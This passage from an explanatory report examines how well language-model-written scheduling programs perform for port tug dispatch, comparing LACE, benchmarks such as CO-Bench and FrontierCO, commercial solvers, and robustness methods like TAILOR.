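| LACE finds better solutions everywhere | 36 problems at 0.870 | 36 at 0.945 |

In the second row, the competitor's programs for nine problems might run out of time on the largest third of the instances and score 0.95 on the rest.

For a port that already has a working program, the improvement in the third row would cut a total wait of 1,000 minutes to about 921. The improvement in the first row would save no time unless the port's problem was one of the three that had failed.

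If no score can exceed 1, LACE failed completely on at most one problem. With two complete failures, the other 34 problems could contribute at most 34 points, for an average of 0.944, which is below LACE's. Its best competitor could have failed completely on up to four. If scores can exceed 1, neither limit holds.

The 2025 results suggest that partial failures had a large effect on scores. FunSearch with o3-mini scored about 30.3 points in total but was fully valid on only 18 problems. Those 18 contributed at most 18 points, so the others must have averaged at least 0.68 even though each included a failure. Many of the programs evidently worked on most instances and failed on some. A system that fixes these failures can gain several points without improving any solution that was already feasible.

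The most useful figures would be the 36 separate scores for LACE and for its best competitor. Even the median would help. It would be the same for both systems in the first two rows of the table but rise from 0.870 to 0.945 in the third. The researchers could also compare the systems only on the instances that both solved, which would show whether LACE's solutions are better or just more often feasible. They would still need to report the failure rates, since a system that fails on all the hard instances could look good on the rest.

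The whole gap could also be due to chance, since language models write different programs each time and three lucky successes would be enough to produce it. Ha and colleagues averaged their results over three runs, but Techno-Science doesn't report whether the LACE figures come from one run or several.

### The four port problems

New problems, such as a tug problem written for this study, have an important advantage over CO-Bench because language models are much less likely to have seen them in training. For decades, researchers have published OR-Library's problems and good methods for solving them, so models have probably seen many of both.

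The disadvantage of new problems is that they have no established reference solutions. Techno-Science reports that the problems were prepared for the study with precise rules and ways to check solutions, but it doesn't report who wrote them or what a score of 1 means. The LACE researchers probably wrote or at least chose the problems themselves. That is normal for a first study, but researchers can easily choose problems that suit their system without meaning to.

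If the instances are small, an exact method can find the optimal schedule to use as the reference, and a score of 0.98 then means that LACE came within about 2 percent of the best possible result. On larger instances, researchers often use the best schedule that any method in the study found. If all the competing programs were infeasible, that schedule could easily be one of LACE's own. Suppose LACE's best run has a total wait of 100 minutes and a typical run has 102. The typical run scores 0.98 against that best run, but if the true optimum is 80 minutes, it should score only 0.78.

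The most surprising result is that all five competitors failed. In CO-Bench, the best agents wrote fully valid programs for about half of the problems. If each of five methods had a 50 percent chance on each of four port problems, and the 20 results were independent, the chance that all 20 would fail would be about one in a million. The results aren't independent, because a difficult constraint can make every method fail. But even if the five methods always succeeded or failed together, the chance of failing on all four problems would be only 1 in 16.

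So either the constraints in these problems are much harder to satisfy than those in CO-Bench, or the competitors lacked something that LACE had. The obvious candidate is its checking tools. If they reported that a tug was 20 minutes late for its second ship, while the other systems received only a score of 0, then the trial mostly showed that error messages are useful. It's also possible that the article is imprecise, and that the five methods failed on only some of the problems.

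Techno-Science says the competitors worked "under the same conditions", which may refer to any of the checking tools, the model or the budget. An equal budget can also mean different things. In different experiments, Ha and colleagues limited systems to three hours, $10 or 500 tested programs. A time limit favors a system that runs many requests in parallel, while a limit on programs favors one that uses more computing on each. More programs alone might not have helped the competitors much, since FunSearch's score in CO-Bench leveled off after about 50 of its 64 programs.

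Sun and colleagues also had to adapt the systems they compared with LACE. Many of these systems originally wrote one rule inside a fixed procedure, and needed different prompts and tools to write complete solvers. If the researchers rushed this work, the competing systems could have failed for reasons that had little to do with their design.

A list of the competitors' errors would settle much of this. In CO-Bench, code that didn't run was the least common failure, and two of the agents, greedy refinement and ReEvo, had more trouble with constraints. If nearly all the port programs broke the same constraint, the researchers should check whether the problem description stated it clearly. They should also report how many instances each program failed on. Under CO-Bench's definition, a program that returns feasible schedules on 99 of 100 instances isn't fully valid, although a port might find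 it useful. The best test would be to give the other systems LACE's checking tools and run them again with the same model.

### Whether the portfolio deserves the credit

Showing that LACE's portfolio caused the whole improvement would require an ablation, a test of the same system with one part removed. Techno-Science doesn't mention one.

A portfolio can raise a CO-Bench score even if none of its programs is better suited to particular instances, because one program can succeed where another fails. Suppose two programs each score 0 on a random 10 percent of instances, where they fail, and 0.95 on the rest. Each averages 0.855 alone. If the failures are independent, both programs fail on only 1 percent of instances, so running both and keeping a feasible solution raises the average to 0.941. The gain of 0.086 is larger than LACE's margin over its best competitor. Real programs often fail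 on the same large instances, so the gain would usually be smaller.

At least four comparisons are necessary, all with the same language model and the same budget for writing programs:

- Run the full search, but use only the program with the best development score for each problem. The drop from 0.945 is the value of having several programs at the end.
- Keep as many programs as LACE does, but choose those with the best individual averages. If the score barely changes, the programs are mostly acting as backups, and it doesn't matter much whether they complement one another.
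- Search for one good program from the start. SpecEvo shows why this is a separate test: it stores up to 50 different programs while it searches, but returns only the best one. Variety can help a system find a good program even if it discards the others afterward.
- Keep the portfolio but remove the checking tools.

Suppose the full system scores 0.945, a single program from the same search scores 0.935, and the version without checking tools scores 0.880. The final portfolio would then add only 0.010, while the checking tools would add 0.065. The final portfolio would account for most of LACE's margin over the competitor only if the single program scored below about 0.907, halfway between LACE's 0.945 and the competitor's 0.870.

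The total running time also has to be equal, so if LACE runs five programs for CO-Bench's full 10 seconds each, the single program should get 50 seconds. LACE can fairly calculate the objective values of the five solutions itself and keep the best feasible one. But if the researchers used the benchmark's hidden evaluation code to choose, the score would be higher than a real user could rely on.

A test on one or two problems wouldn't be enough, as the SpecEvo ablations show. Ha and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their system on two geometry problems. When they limited the expensive model to small repairs, the average result fell by 0.49 percent on one problem and 12.47 percent on the other. Keeping several programs could similarly be essential for tugs and useless for packing boxes, so the LACE researchers would need to report the effect on each of the 36 problems.

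A fair comparison between one program and several can be hard to define, because a single program can contain several heuristics. In one CO-Bench run on the traveling salesman problem, the agent's final program used different heuristics for instances of different sizes, which made it a small portfolio with its own selector. If LACE's single-program version can't switch heuristics in this way, the ablation will make the portfolio look more valuable than it is.

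## Comparing generated programs with commercial solvers and human experts

Techno-Science reports comparisons of LACE only with other AI methods, but ports can already buy software that schedules tugs. Suppose the total wait is 900 minutes with LACE's schedules, 1,000 with those of the best competing AI system, and 850 with those of a commercial product. LACE beats the other AI system, but the port would be better off using the commercial product.

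At least two such products exist. Innovez One sells a system that predicts how long each harbor operation will take and recommends assignments, which planners can override. Seatrade Maritime's *Transforming harbour operations with AI* reports that an audit by one port found savings of around 20 percent in tug travel time. The article relies heavily on the vendor's account, so the figure is only a rough guide. Another product, OptiPort, suggests which tug to use for each job and how fast it should sail. Port Hedland in Australia was the fourth port in the world to use AI-assisted dispatch, according to a company press release, The Maritime Executive's *Westug Goes Live with AI-Assisted Dispatch in Port Hedland*.

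A port can also write its constraints in the language of a general-purpose solver. Gurobi, CP Optimizer, Hexaly and OptalCP are commercial solvers, and Google's CP-SAT is free.

### How a general-purpose solver works

A solver for scheduling problems spends much of its time ruling out start times. Take the spread-out port with one tug and two ships. The tug needs 30 minutes to reach ship A and 5 to reach ship B, and the trip between the ships takes 30. Serving A takes 20 minutes and serving B takes 40. Suppose no ship may wait more than 78 minutes. The solver begins with a range of possible start times for each ship, from minute 30 to 78 for A and from 5 to 78 for B. It then shrinks these ranges:

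- If A goes first, B can't start before minute 30 + 20 + 30 = 80, which is too late. B must therefore go first.
- B starts at minute 5 at the earliest, so A can't start before minute 5 + 40 + 30 = 75.
- A must start by minute 78, so B must start by minute 78 − 70 = 8.

This process, called constraint propagation, leaves minutes 75 to 78 for A and 5 to 8 for B without any guessing.

With more ships, propagation usually stops before it has determined the order of every pair. The solver then branches by picking two ships, assuming that one goes first, and propagating again. If some ship runs out of possible start times, the solver abandons that assumption and tries the opposite order. With 20 ships in one queue, proving that ship A must come before ship B eliminates half of the 2.4 quintillion possible orders.

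Bounds let the solver discard even more. To get a lower bound, it solves a relaxation, an easier version of the problem with some constraints removed. Removing constraints can only add schedules, so the lowest total wait in the relaxation can't be higher than the true minimum. If we ignore the trip between the two ships, as the faulty checker for this port did, the lowest total wait is 50 minutes. Every real schedule therefore has a total wait of at least 50 minutes, and the best one has 80.

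Some relaxations are much weaker. Solvers like Gurobi and CPLEX often let variables that should be 0 or 1 take values in between. In the tug model, suppose M is 1,000 and y is 0.5 for both orders of the two ships. This subtracts 500 minutes from each no-overlap constraint, so neither has any effect. Each ship can then start as soon as the tug could first reach it, and the bound falls to 30 + 5 = 35 minutes.

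A lower bound limits how much a schedule can still be improved. If the port has a schedule with a total wait of 80 minutes and the bound is 50, no other schedule can save more than 30 minutes. If the solver later raises the bound to 80, the port can stop looking. With only a heuristic, the port can't know whether a total of 60 is possible. Bounds also help catch errors, since a reported total wait of 45 minutes for this port must be wrong.

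### The job-shop study

Albrecht and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could replace a commercial solver. In their November 2026 study, an agent's program came within 0.6 percent of the lower bound on the job shop with 100 jobs and 1,000 machines.

The LACE paper uses problems that other researchers had studied for years, with public data, published bounds and schedules that are easy to check. It also uses large instances for which nobody had proved a schedule optimal and on which commercial solvers were often far from the lower bound. These are reasonable targets for new records, but they are also the instances on which solvers are easiest to beat, so we can't infer from the results how an agent would do on an ordinary day's schedule.

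The agent was Claude Code, which writes and runs programs by itself. It had no access to commercial solvers. In the autonomous runs, it received a target and a description of one instance, and worked without human input for up to five hours, normally on four processor cores. In the assisted runs, the researchers supplied goals, feedback and papers but wrote no solver code. The first experiments used Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and some later ones used newer Claude models. A checker that shared no code with the solvers tested every schedule. Before that, it had rejected all the deliberately corrupted schedules the researchers gave it.

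Sixteen autonomous sessions worked on the large job shop, and 15 returned a feasible schedule. The six Opus sessions produced schedules lasting between 527,000 and 533,386 time units, and five beat the previous record of 533,080. The nine successful Sonnet sessions produced schedules lasting between 535,930 and 554,332 time units, so none beat the record.

The best session did badly at first. Its first four solvers barely improved a simple schedule of 593,321. After 42 minutes, the agent stopped trying to shorten a feasible schedule. Instead, it fixed a finishing time T and looked for a schedule that met it. If a job has length L, and one of its operations would start at time e if the job never had to wait, the operation's actual start time s has to satisfy

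e ≤ s ≤ e + (T − L).

The longest job takes 522,298 time units, so a target of 527,000 leaves it only 4,702 units of waiting. The program started with a schedule in which machines had overlapping operations, then shifted operations within the time windows allowed by the target until no overlaps remained. Each time it succeeded, it lowered the target by 1,000. The first version reached 540,999 in about a minute. The windows resemble the ranges in constraint propagation, and exact methods have used the idea since the 1990s, but the agent applied it to 100,000 operations.

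The researchers then ran the finished program, CP Optimizer and Hexaly on the same workstation for 30 minutes each. The table shows the best finishing time from three runs and how far it was above the lower bound.

| Program | One core | 16 cores |
|---|---|---|
| CP Optimizer | 546,035 (4.5%) | 543,034 (4.0%) |
| Hexaly | 541,764 (3.7%) | 539,566 (3.3%) |
| Agent's program | 525,999 (0.7%) | 525,515 (0.6%) |

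The program also worked on the nine other instances of this type without changes. With 16 cores, its schedules were on average 0.53 percent above the lower bound, compared with 3.30 percent for Hexaly and 3.79 percent for CP Optimizer. On all ten instances, its worst run beat the best run of either solver.

The agent's program decisively beat those two solvers with their default settings, but an expert might have improved the solvers by tuning them or by writing a model that uses the same windows. The researchers also didn't run OptalCP, which held the previous record, on their workstation. OptalCP had needed three hours to reach 533,080. The agent's program got below that in 3 to 16 seconds on one core, depending on its starting target, so a rerun of OptalCP would probably not have reversed the result.

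### Where the solvers did better

The margin was smaller on flexible job shops, where an operation can run on any of several machines. Albrecht and colleagues used 60 instances and gave each program two minutes. The schedules from an agent-written program were on average 0.60 percent longer than the best known ones, compared with 1.42 percent for CP Optimizer, 2.85 percent for Hexaly and 6.42 percent for CP-SAT. The agent's program beat CP Optimizer on 31 instances, tied on 21 and lost on 8.

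The third type of problem is the closest to tug scheduling, because two vehicles carry jobs between machines and often travel empty from one job to the next. On one set of ten instances, the agent's program improved on the best valid published result seven times. In its best schedule for the largest instance, the two vehicles were never idle. On another set of 21, an approach built on CP Optimizer beat the agent's program 20 times and tied once. Processing took much longer than travel in that set, so the machines were the bottleneck, and a program that specialized in vehicle routes could do little about them. A program designed for days when tugs are scarce could have the same problem at a port where berths or the channel cause most of the delays.

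A better lower bound also makes it easier to judge the schedules for the vehicle problems. Earlier bounds ignored empty travel, but jobs never return to the loading station, so the vehicles have to go back there empty to collect more. With 20 jobs and two vehicles, they must make at least 18 such trips. Counting these trips raised the bound for the largest instance from 386.8 to 456. The agent's best schedule took 499, so it could be shortened by at most 43 time units, rather than the roughly 112 that the earlier bound allowed.

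Eleven published results are below the new lower bounds, so they are impossible with the public data files. One reported schedule took 816 time units on an instance where the bound is 901. Ten of the eleven came from one machine learning study that didn't publish its schedules. The impossible results may come from different data or a missing constraint. The researchers also rejected two published schedules because they assign an operation to a machine that can't perform it.

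These decisions helped the researchers' own results. The agent's program set records on seven of the ten instances in the first set, but it would have set only five if they had accepted every published number. Readers don't have to trust the researchers to accept the bounds, though. Claude Opus 5.5 derived them, the researchers checked the proofs, and two solvers confirmed the values.

### What the programs cost

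The session that produced the winning job-shop program took 101.6 minutes and cost $10.07. IBM charges $320 per user per month for a developer subscription that includes CP Optimizer, although it is free for academic use.

The $10 figure underestimates the design cost, because nobody knew in advance which session would succeed. The 16 sessions took 48 hours in total, and the 15 with a recorded cost came to $167. A port that paid for one Sonnet session could expect a schedule of about 541,641, the median of the successful ones, which is almost the same as the 541,764 that Hexaly reached in 30 minutes on one core. The cost also excludes the time the researchers spent on goals, review and checking. For a port, staff time would probably cost far more than the language model.

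### Agents against human experts

Operations research projects usually begin with incomplete instructions from a client rather than a prepared benchmark file. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 31 tasks from paid projects in ten industrial settings. The projects were worth $3.68 million in total and took an average of 4.7 months. For each task, the agents received the client's original data and a short brief, could ask a simulated client for more facts, and had up to 12 hours.

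The benchmark compares each agent's solution with the one the client had accepted from a human expert. When the objective is a cost, the score is the expert's cost divided by the agent's, so an agent that halves the cost scores 2. If the agent's solution breaks a constraint in any test case, the agent scores 0 on that task. Eleven models attempted every task five times. The table shows four of the results.

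| Model | Feasible | Quality when feasible | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 97.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | 100.6% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.4% | 100.0% | 77.4% |
| Hy3 | 45.2% | 96.9% | 43.8% |

When the agents' solutions were feasible, they were about as good as the experts'. Infeasible solutions account for 11.6 of the 13.4 points that separate Grok 4.6 from the expert. Many errors came from misunderstanding the problem. Faulty implementation was the most common type of error for only two of the 11 models.

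The expert's overall score is 100 percent by definition, because the benchmark includes only solutions that clients accepted. A new project by the same expert could fail. The models' scores also depend heavily on the software around them. Switching from Claude Code, which was used for these results, to OpenAI's Codex raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 85.0 to 93.6 percent but lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's from 63.2 to 34.4 percent.

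Wang and colleagues also compared the methods used by the experts and the agents. The experts called a general-purpose solver in 93.5 percent of tasks, compared with 78.0 percent for the agents. The agents more often used simple rules that build a solution step by step, in 29.6 percent of tasks compared with 19.4 percent for the experts. The experts more often broke a problem into smaller ones, in 41.9 percent of tasks compared with 23.2 percent for the agents.

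Most of the experts' programs contained a solver, so people don't always have to choose between a custom program and a solver. Calling a solver more often doesn't guarantee a high score, though. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro used solvers in 87.1 percent of tasks but scored only 64.8 percent overall.

### Much larger instances

*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generated programs still work when instances become very large. (It is a different benchmark from FrontierOR, on which Claude Fable 5 struggled.) FrontierCO covers eight problems, each with an easy set that good existing methods can handle and a hard set that is mostly unsolved. The largest traveling salesman instance has 10 million cities. Each program had one processor core and one hour per instance.

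Three AI systems, FunSearch, ReEvo and Self-Refine, wrote programs for all eight problems. The paper names the language model only for Self-Refine, which used OpenAI's o4-mini from 2025. The results are gaps to the best known solution, calculated as 1 minus the CO-Bench score. An infeasible solution counts as a gap of 100 percent. In the table, "best AI program" means the best result from the three systems in that column, which favors the AI side. In the p-median problem, the program chooses sites for facilities with limited capacity and assigns customers to them.

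| Problem | Existing method, easy | Best AI program, easy | Existing method, hard | Best AI program, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveling salesman | 0.03% | 5.65% | 2.89% | 32.00% |
| Vehicle routing | 0.11% | 3.86% | 6.74% | 6.52% |
| p-median | 0.53% | 2.84% | 0.32% | 70.64% |
| Flexible job shop | 0.00% | 5.05% | 0.01% | 1.14% |

A gap of 32 percent means that the tours were about 47 percent longer than the best known ones. Across all eight problems, an AI program beat the existing method in only two of the 16 sets. One was the hard vehicle routing set, where the difference is too small to mean much with only ten instances.

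The systems fail on large instances partly because they developed their programs on much smaller ones. For the p-median problem, they wrote and tested programs on instances with 500 possible sites. Instances in the hard set have between 10,510 and 498,378 sites, and some programs ran out of memory or time before finding any solution. A port should therefore include its busiest days in the development set, or create even busier ones.

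ReEvo had the smallest average gaps, at 7.25 percent on the easy sets and 19.25 percent on the hard ones. The averages don't isolate the effect of instance size, because some hard sets contain smaller instances than the easy sets do. In the Steiner tree problem, which asks for the network with the lowest total weight that connects certain points, the hard instances have at most 4,096 points and the easy ones at least 7,565.

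These results are also out of date for current models. FrontierCO's easy flexible job shops are the same 60 instances that Albrecht and colleagues used in August 2026 and later. The best AI program in FrontierCO had a gap of about 5 percent after an hour on one core, while the program from Claude Opus 5 had an average gap of 0.60 percent after two minutes on eight threads. Besides having a better model, the newer agent practiced on three of the 60 instances and had some human guidance. Even so, the FrontierCO numbers are a poor basis for predicting what an agent can do at the end of 2026.

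### A fair comparison

A port or a research group can compare a generated program with a solver in the following way:

1. Choose the instances before seeing any results. Take them from ordinary and busy days, and keep them out of the program's development set.
2. Give both sides the same constraints and objective, and run them on the same machine with the same number of cores. Record the best schedule after one minute, ten minutes and an hour, because the ranking may change.
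3. Choose a solver that suits the problem. On the large job shop, CPLEX found no schedule in ten minutes, while CP-SAT, CP Optimizer and OptalCP all did. A program that beats CPLEX hasn't necessarily beaten the best solver.
4. Have someone who knows the solver tune it, with a budget similar to the one for designing the program. If the program receives a starting schedule or a target, give the solver the same.
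5. Check every schedule with code that neither side wrote, and compare the results with a valid lower bound.
6. Report all runs, including crashes and infeasible schedules, with the median and worst results.
7. Count the cost of designing the program, including failed sessions and staff time, as well as the cost of building the solver's model and paying for its license.

Step 4 is the most debatable. Albrecht and colleagues used standard models and default settings because a typical user would do the same. This is the right test for a port with no optimization expert, which would have to choose between an untuned solver and an agent. But it can't show that the agent's program is better than what a good expert could achieve with the solver. Ideally, a study would compare the agent's program with both the untuned solver and one set up by an expert.

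For step 7, suppose that designing and checking a program costs $6,000, while building a solver model costs $4,000. If the program's schedules save $10 more in fuel per day than the solver's, recovering the extra $2,000 takes 200 days, and the better program can easily be a bad investment for a small port.

### When to use which

A port should usually try a solver first, because the published tug cases are small. The Huanghua and Guangzhou cases had at most 25 jobs, compared with 100,000 operations in the large job shop. If CP-SAT proves within a few minutes that a schedule is optimal, no heuristic can improve on it under the same rules. A solver also helps when rules change often, because the port can add a constraint without redesigning the search.

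A generated heuristic makes more sense when the solver's best schedule is still far above the lower bound at the time limit, or when the port needs an answer in seconds. It also helps if the instances have a similar structure every day, because the port can then reuse the program often enough to justify the work of designing it. But a large gap may come from a weak bound rather than a bad schedule, as with the 35 minutes in the two-ship example, so the port should check whether the heuristic finds a better schedule.

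Combining a heuristic with a solver is often the best option. The heuristic can quickly find a good schedule and pass it to the solver, which tries to improve it or prove that it is optimal. One autonomous session did this with CP-SAT and proved that its schedule for a flexible job shop was optimal.

An agent can also choose which problems to give the solver. In a later experiment, Albrecht and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 work on the flexible job shops for 13.5 hours, starting from the earlier programs and schedules. It had CP-SAT search for schedules with a particular finishing time or a limit on it, and this solved six open instances to optimality. CP-SAT had been the weakest of the four programs in the two-minute test, but here it benefited from both more computing time and a narrower problem.

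## Putting generated programs to work in a port

No port is known to use LACE. Techno-Science names none, and the trials it describes used prepared problems with precise rules. In a working port, the data change during the day and some of the rules are unwritten.

Ships are often late. The Maritime Executive's *Svitzer* (2026), a press release from a towage company, reports that fewer than half of the world's container ships arrived on time in August 2026 and the late ones were 6.81 days behind on average. A ship that is several days late moves into another day's schedule, but a delay of minutes can change which schedule is best.

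In the spread-out port with one tug and two ships, the tug should serve ship B first if both ships are ready at minute 0. If B is L minutes late, where L is at least 5, and the tug waits for it, ship A waits L + 70 minutes and B does not wait. If the tug serves A first, A waits 30 minutes and B waits 80 − L, for a total of 110 − L. The tug should therefore serve A first if B will be more than 20 minutes late.

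Better forecasts help with this. In June 2026, the port of Incheon in South Korea began using AI to predict when ships will reach its lock. PortNews' *Incheon port cuts vessel arrival forecast errors by 76% using AI* (2026) reports that the average error over five months was 4.5 minutes, compared with 18.8 minutes for the times the ships reported. With an error that large, ships are probably more than 20 minutes late fairly often. The port authority, which supplied the figures, also says that tug operators now wait less, but it doesn't say how much less.

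Forecasts of arrival times don't help when a tug breaks down or fog closes the channel. The port then needs a new schedule quickly, and the program has to work under conditions that may not have appeared in any of the instances used to develop it.

### Rules that nobody has written down

In November 2026, engineering professor Shinkyu Park gave Arab News an example of an unwritten rule. A planner may know that a ship with hazardous cargo shouldn't berth beside certain other ships.

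Some ports have very little in writing. Seatrade Maritime quotes Yeo of Innovez One, the tug software company, on visiting a large port whose control room had a five-meter wall of whiteboards. Yeo said such systems rest on "one person's understanding of the vessel and port movements". The problem is real, though Yeo has software to sell. Yeo also said that an experienced pilot can turn a ship much faster than others, so a planner who knows who is on duty can estimate service times better than a program that uses one fixed time per ship.

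A first model can omit even rules that seem obvious. Riviera's *First milestone reached on quantum tug scheduling program* reports that a research project on tug scheduling in Hamburg added crew rest and tug maintenance to make its model realistic. A program that ignores rest periods can easily look more efficient than the human planner because it has more working hours to assign.

Park suggested that staff could describe such rules in plain language and have a language model translate them. Park also said that critical safety requirements must be fixed constraints and that people should make the final decisions.

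### From plain language to code

*PortAgent* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of translation in a simulation of driverless vehicles that carry containers around a terminal. Terminals have different roads, fleets and rules, so dispatching software written for one may not work in another. The system receives a map, a list of vehicles and trips, and a local rule in words, such as "That road between node 6 and node 7 can't be used today." A single language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then looks up a worked example, plans a mathematical model, writes a program that calls Gurobi, and revises the program if it crashes.

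The simulated terminal had 30 vehicles and 20 locations. The researchers tried three kinds of rule: a closed road, a road that a tall vehicle can't use, and a compulsory route for dangerous goods. They used five sets of trips for each and worded every rule in three ways, which made 45 cases. All 45 programs ran, and 42 gave the same result as one written by a human expert. The process averaged about 83 seconds. In a separate test on 15 cases, the success rate fell from 93 percent to 33 percent when PortAgent couldn't revise its programs, and to 27 percent when it had no worked examples.

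The three failures are the most useful result for a port. In each case the program ran without an error but implemented the rule incorrectly. One program confined a vehicle's entire trip to the dangerous-goods route, although only part of the trip had to follow it. PortAgent couldn't correct this because it revises a program only after an error message. A port could catch such mistakes by asking the person who knows the rule for two small schedules, one that obeys it and one that breaks it, and running the new check on both.

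PortAgent solved all 15 cases when the rules were worded mathematically, 14 when they were worded as an engineer would put them, and 13 when they were in everyday language. Because these differences were not statistically significant, Hu and colleagues conclude that PortAgent eliminates the need for specialists. The evidence is too weak to support this, since a test with so few cases could easily miss a real difference of that size.

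The test also used only one road network, so it is better evidence about handling new rules than about moving software between terminals. The mathematical model has no congestion or collisions, so each vehicle's best route doesn't depend on the other vehicles. In tug scheduling, by contrast, giving a tug to one ship can delay several others.

### Repairing a schedule after an emergency

In an emergency, the scheduling program itself may need to change. *MAFIG* (Zhao, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits only a small part of the code. A language model first divides the scheduling software into separate functions. When someone reports an emergency, one small model identifies the affected functions, and a second rewrites them or adds new ones. The system tests each new function by running it before adding it to the library.

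The port test simulated berth and crane scheduling with 199 emergencies in five categories. MAFIG handled 196 of them (98.49 percent) in an average of 0.33 seconds. GLM-4.7, the best of the four large models compared, handled 179 in an average of 27.44 seconds.

Most of MAFIG's success comes from its design and training, since the small model it uses, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, handled only 26 percent of the emergencies by itself. Dividing the work between two copies of the model raised this to 63 percent. The remaining improvement came from training the copies on a larger model's solutions, with just 30 examples for finding the affected functions and 80 for rewriting them.

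For tugs, the gain in accuracy matters more than the gain in speed. A port can usually wait half a minute for a new schedule, but 20 failed repairs in 199 would be a serious problem. It is also unclear how well MAFIG would handle an emergency unlike those in its training examples. The large models were not trained on those examples, so the comparison favors MAFIG.

Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they judged whether a repair succeeded. A trial run that checks only for crashes would miss the kind of mistake PortAgent made. A port would need to run its full checker on the repaired program's schedules. It should also remove temporary repairs when the emergency is over. MAFIG keeps new functions for later use, so a rule that closes a berth after an accident could remain in the library after the berth reopens.

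### What ports already use

Qingdao Port's Berth Planning Agent, in service since November 2025, decides where and when ships berth based on their schedules, the tides and other constraints. It produces a plan within seconds and sends instructions directly to port equipment, according to People's Daily Online. The port describes it as an AI agent that makes plans, whereas LACE writes programs that make plans.

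The port's staff put the agent's accuracy at about 80 percent. Qingdao News (2025) describes this as the share of berth arrangements that are correct, but it is unclear what counts as correct. It could mean that the plan matched what a human planner would have done, or that the ship used the planned berth. If the figure applies to individual ships and the errors are independent, a plan for ten ships would be entirely correct only about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107).

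The accounts also differ on how much work people still do. OhmyNews' *전통적인 항구에 'AI 두뇌'를 탑재하면 생기는 일* (2026), a South Korean report on a June 2026 visit to the port, says that people no longer make the berth plans. Zhao Weili, the port's automation director, said only that the agent has significantly reduced the planners' workload. Zhao's account is more plausible, because someone presumably has to handle the other 20 percent. Neither account gives the change in waiting times, which would be the best evidence that the agent helps.

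OptiPort is the closest example in service for tugs. It uses machine learning and mathematical optimization. Clean Shipping International's *Tug deployment software saves fuel and emissions* reports, based on the vendor's account, that it has scheduled tugs in Los Angeles, Long Beach, Port Arthur and Tampa since early 2022. This shows that ports will let software schedule their tugs, but it isn't evidence about programs written by language models.

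### Why a good average can hide bad days

Suppose a port compares two new programs with its old rule on the same 20 days. The table shows invented total waiting times in minutes:

| Days | Old rule | Program X | Program Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 ordinary days | 300 each | 260 each | 290 each |
| 1 foggy day | 500 | 480 | 490 |
| 1 day with a broken tug | 400 | 900 | 390 |
| Average | 315 | 303 | 305 |

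Program X has the shortest average wait, but it more than doubles the wait on the day a tug breaks down. It might save time on ordinary days by keeping every tug fully booked, which leaves no spare when one fails. Program Y's average is two minutes longer, but its waits are shorter than the old rule's every day. Most ports would prefer Y, but a search that keeps only the program with the shortest average wait would discard it.

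Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, designed a system called TAILOR to find programs like Y. It runs the new program and the old rule on the same case and computes

Δ = (cost of the new program) − (cost of the old rule).

A positive Δ means the new program did worse, which is called a regression. TAILOR looks for a program that minimizes the average of the worst 5 percent of these differences, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR reflects both how often regressions occur and how severe they are. Here the worst 5 percent is one day, so the CVaR is +500 for X and −10 for Y.

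Simpler measures can hide the problem. The 95th percentile of Δ is the value that 95 percent of days don't exceed. It is −20 for X, because 19 of the 20 days are at or below that, and −10 for Y. X looks better by this measure, and would even if the wait on its worst day were 5,000 minutes. Looking at the longest waits without comparing them with the old rule's can also mislead, since a long wait may just reflect a difficult day, such as the foggy one.

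A negative CVaR guarantees a better average, because the overall average of Δ can't be higher than the average of its worst 5 percent. It also guarantees that the new program's worst gaps to the optimal schedule are smaller on average than the old rule's. On the 5 percent of days when the new program is furthest from the optimum, its gap is the old rule's gap plus Δ. The old rule's average gap on these days can't exceed its average on its own worst 5 percent, and the average Δ can't exceed the CVaR. So if the CVaR is negative, the new program's average gap on these days must be smaller than the old rule's average on its own worst 5 percent. Neither guarantee requires computing an optimal schedule.

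In the main experiment, programs had to accept or reject requests to a data center with limited capacity, without knowing how many more would arrive. The old rule was first come, first served. Claude Opus 5 wrote the programs using two days of records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the researchers tested them on five later days. The figures in the table are averages over five runs, except those for the rule designed by people. Changes are relative to the old rule's average value.

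| What the search optimized | Average improvement | Cases with a regression | Average change in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Δ | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| Average Δ, with difficult cases added | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% worse |
| 95th percentile of Δ | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% better |
| CVaR of Δ (TAILOR) | 12.3% | Under 0.01% | 6.0% better |
| None (rule designed by people) | 6.2% | 0% | 2.4% better |

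The programs with the best averages rejected many low-value requests to save capacity for better ones. This worked when many more requests came, but left capacity unused when few did. TAILOR's programs limited how much they rejected. A tug program could also leave capacity unused by holding back its strongest tug for a large ship that never comes.

Adding difficult cases to the search didn't prevent regressions, because large gains elsewhere could still offset them. Other systems that create hard instances but still judge programs by their average may have the same problem.

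TAILOR was more robust, but its average improvement was less than half of what the search for the best average achieved. Two other case studies showed no such trade-off. For packing virtual machines onto servers, TAILOR's average improvement was 14 percent larger than that of the programs optimized for the average, and its result in the worst 5 percent was 25 percent better. For choosing server locations, TAILOR raised the average improvement from 4.71 to 7.84 percent and turned a 0.65 percent loss in the worst 5 percent into a 0.57 percent gain.

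TAILOR tests each finished program on about 28,000 new cases and certifies it if the CVaR is negative with 99 percent confidence. It certified 24 of 35 runs, including at least two on each of six problems. None of the five runs on the seventh problem, a packing problem, passed.

A port can't easily get such a certificate from its own records, because 28,000 days is about 77 years. It could use simulated days, but the certificate would then apply only to days like those in the simulation.

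Quiet days are another obstacle, because the old rule may already schedule them optimally. If it is optimal on more than 5 percent of all days, no program can have a negative CVaR. Karimi and colleagues excluded a machine-scheduling problem because a simple rule was already optimal on at least 35.5 percent of cases. A port could leave quiet days out of the calculation, or require only that no day gets much worse.

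### Introducing a program step by step

A port can limit the damage from a bad program by introducing it gradually. Each of these steps can reveal a different failure:

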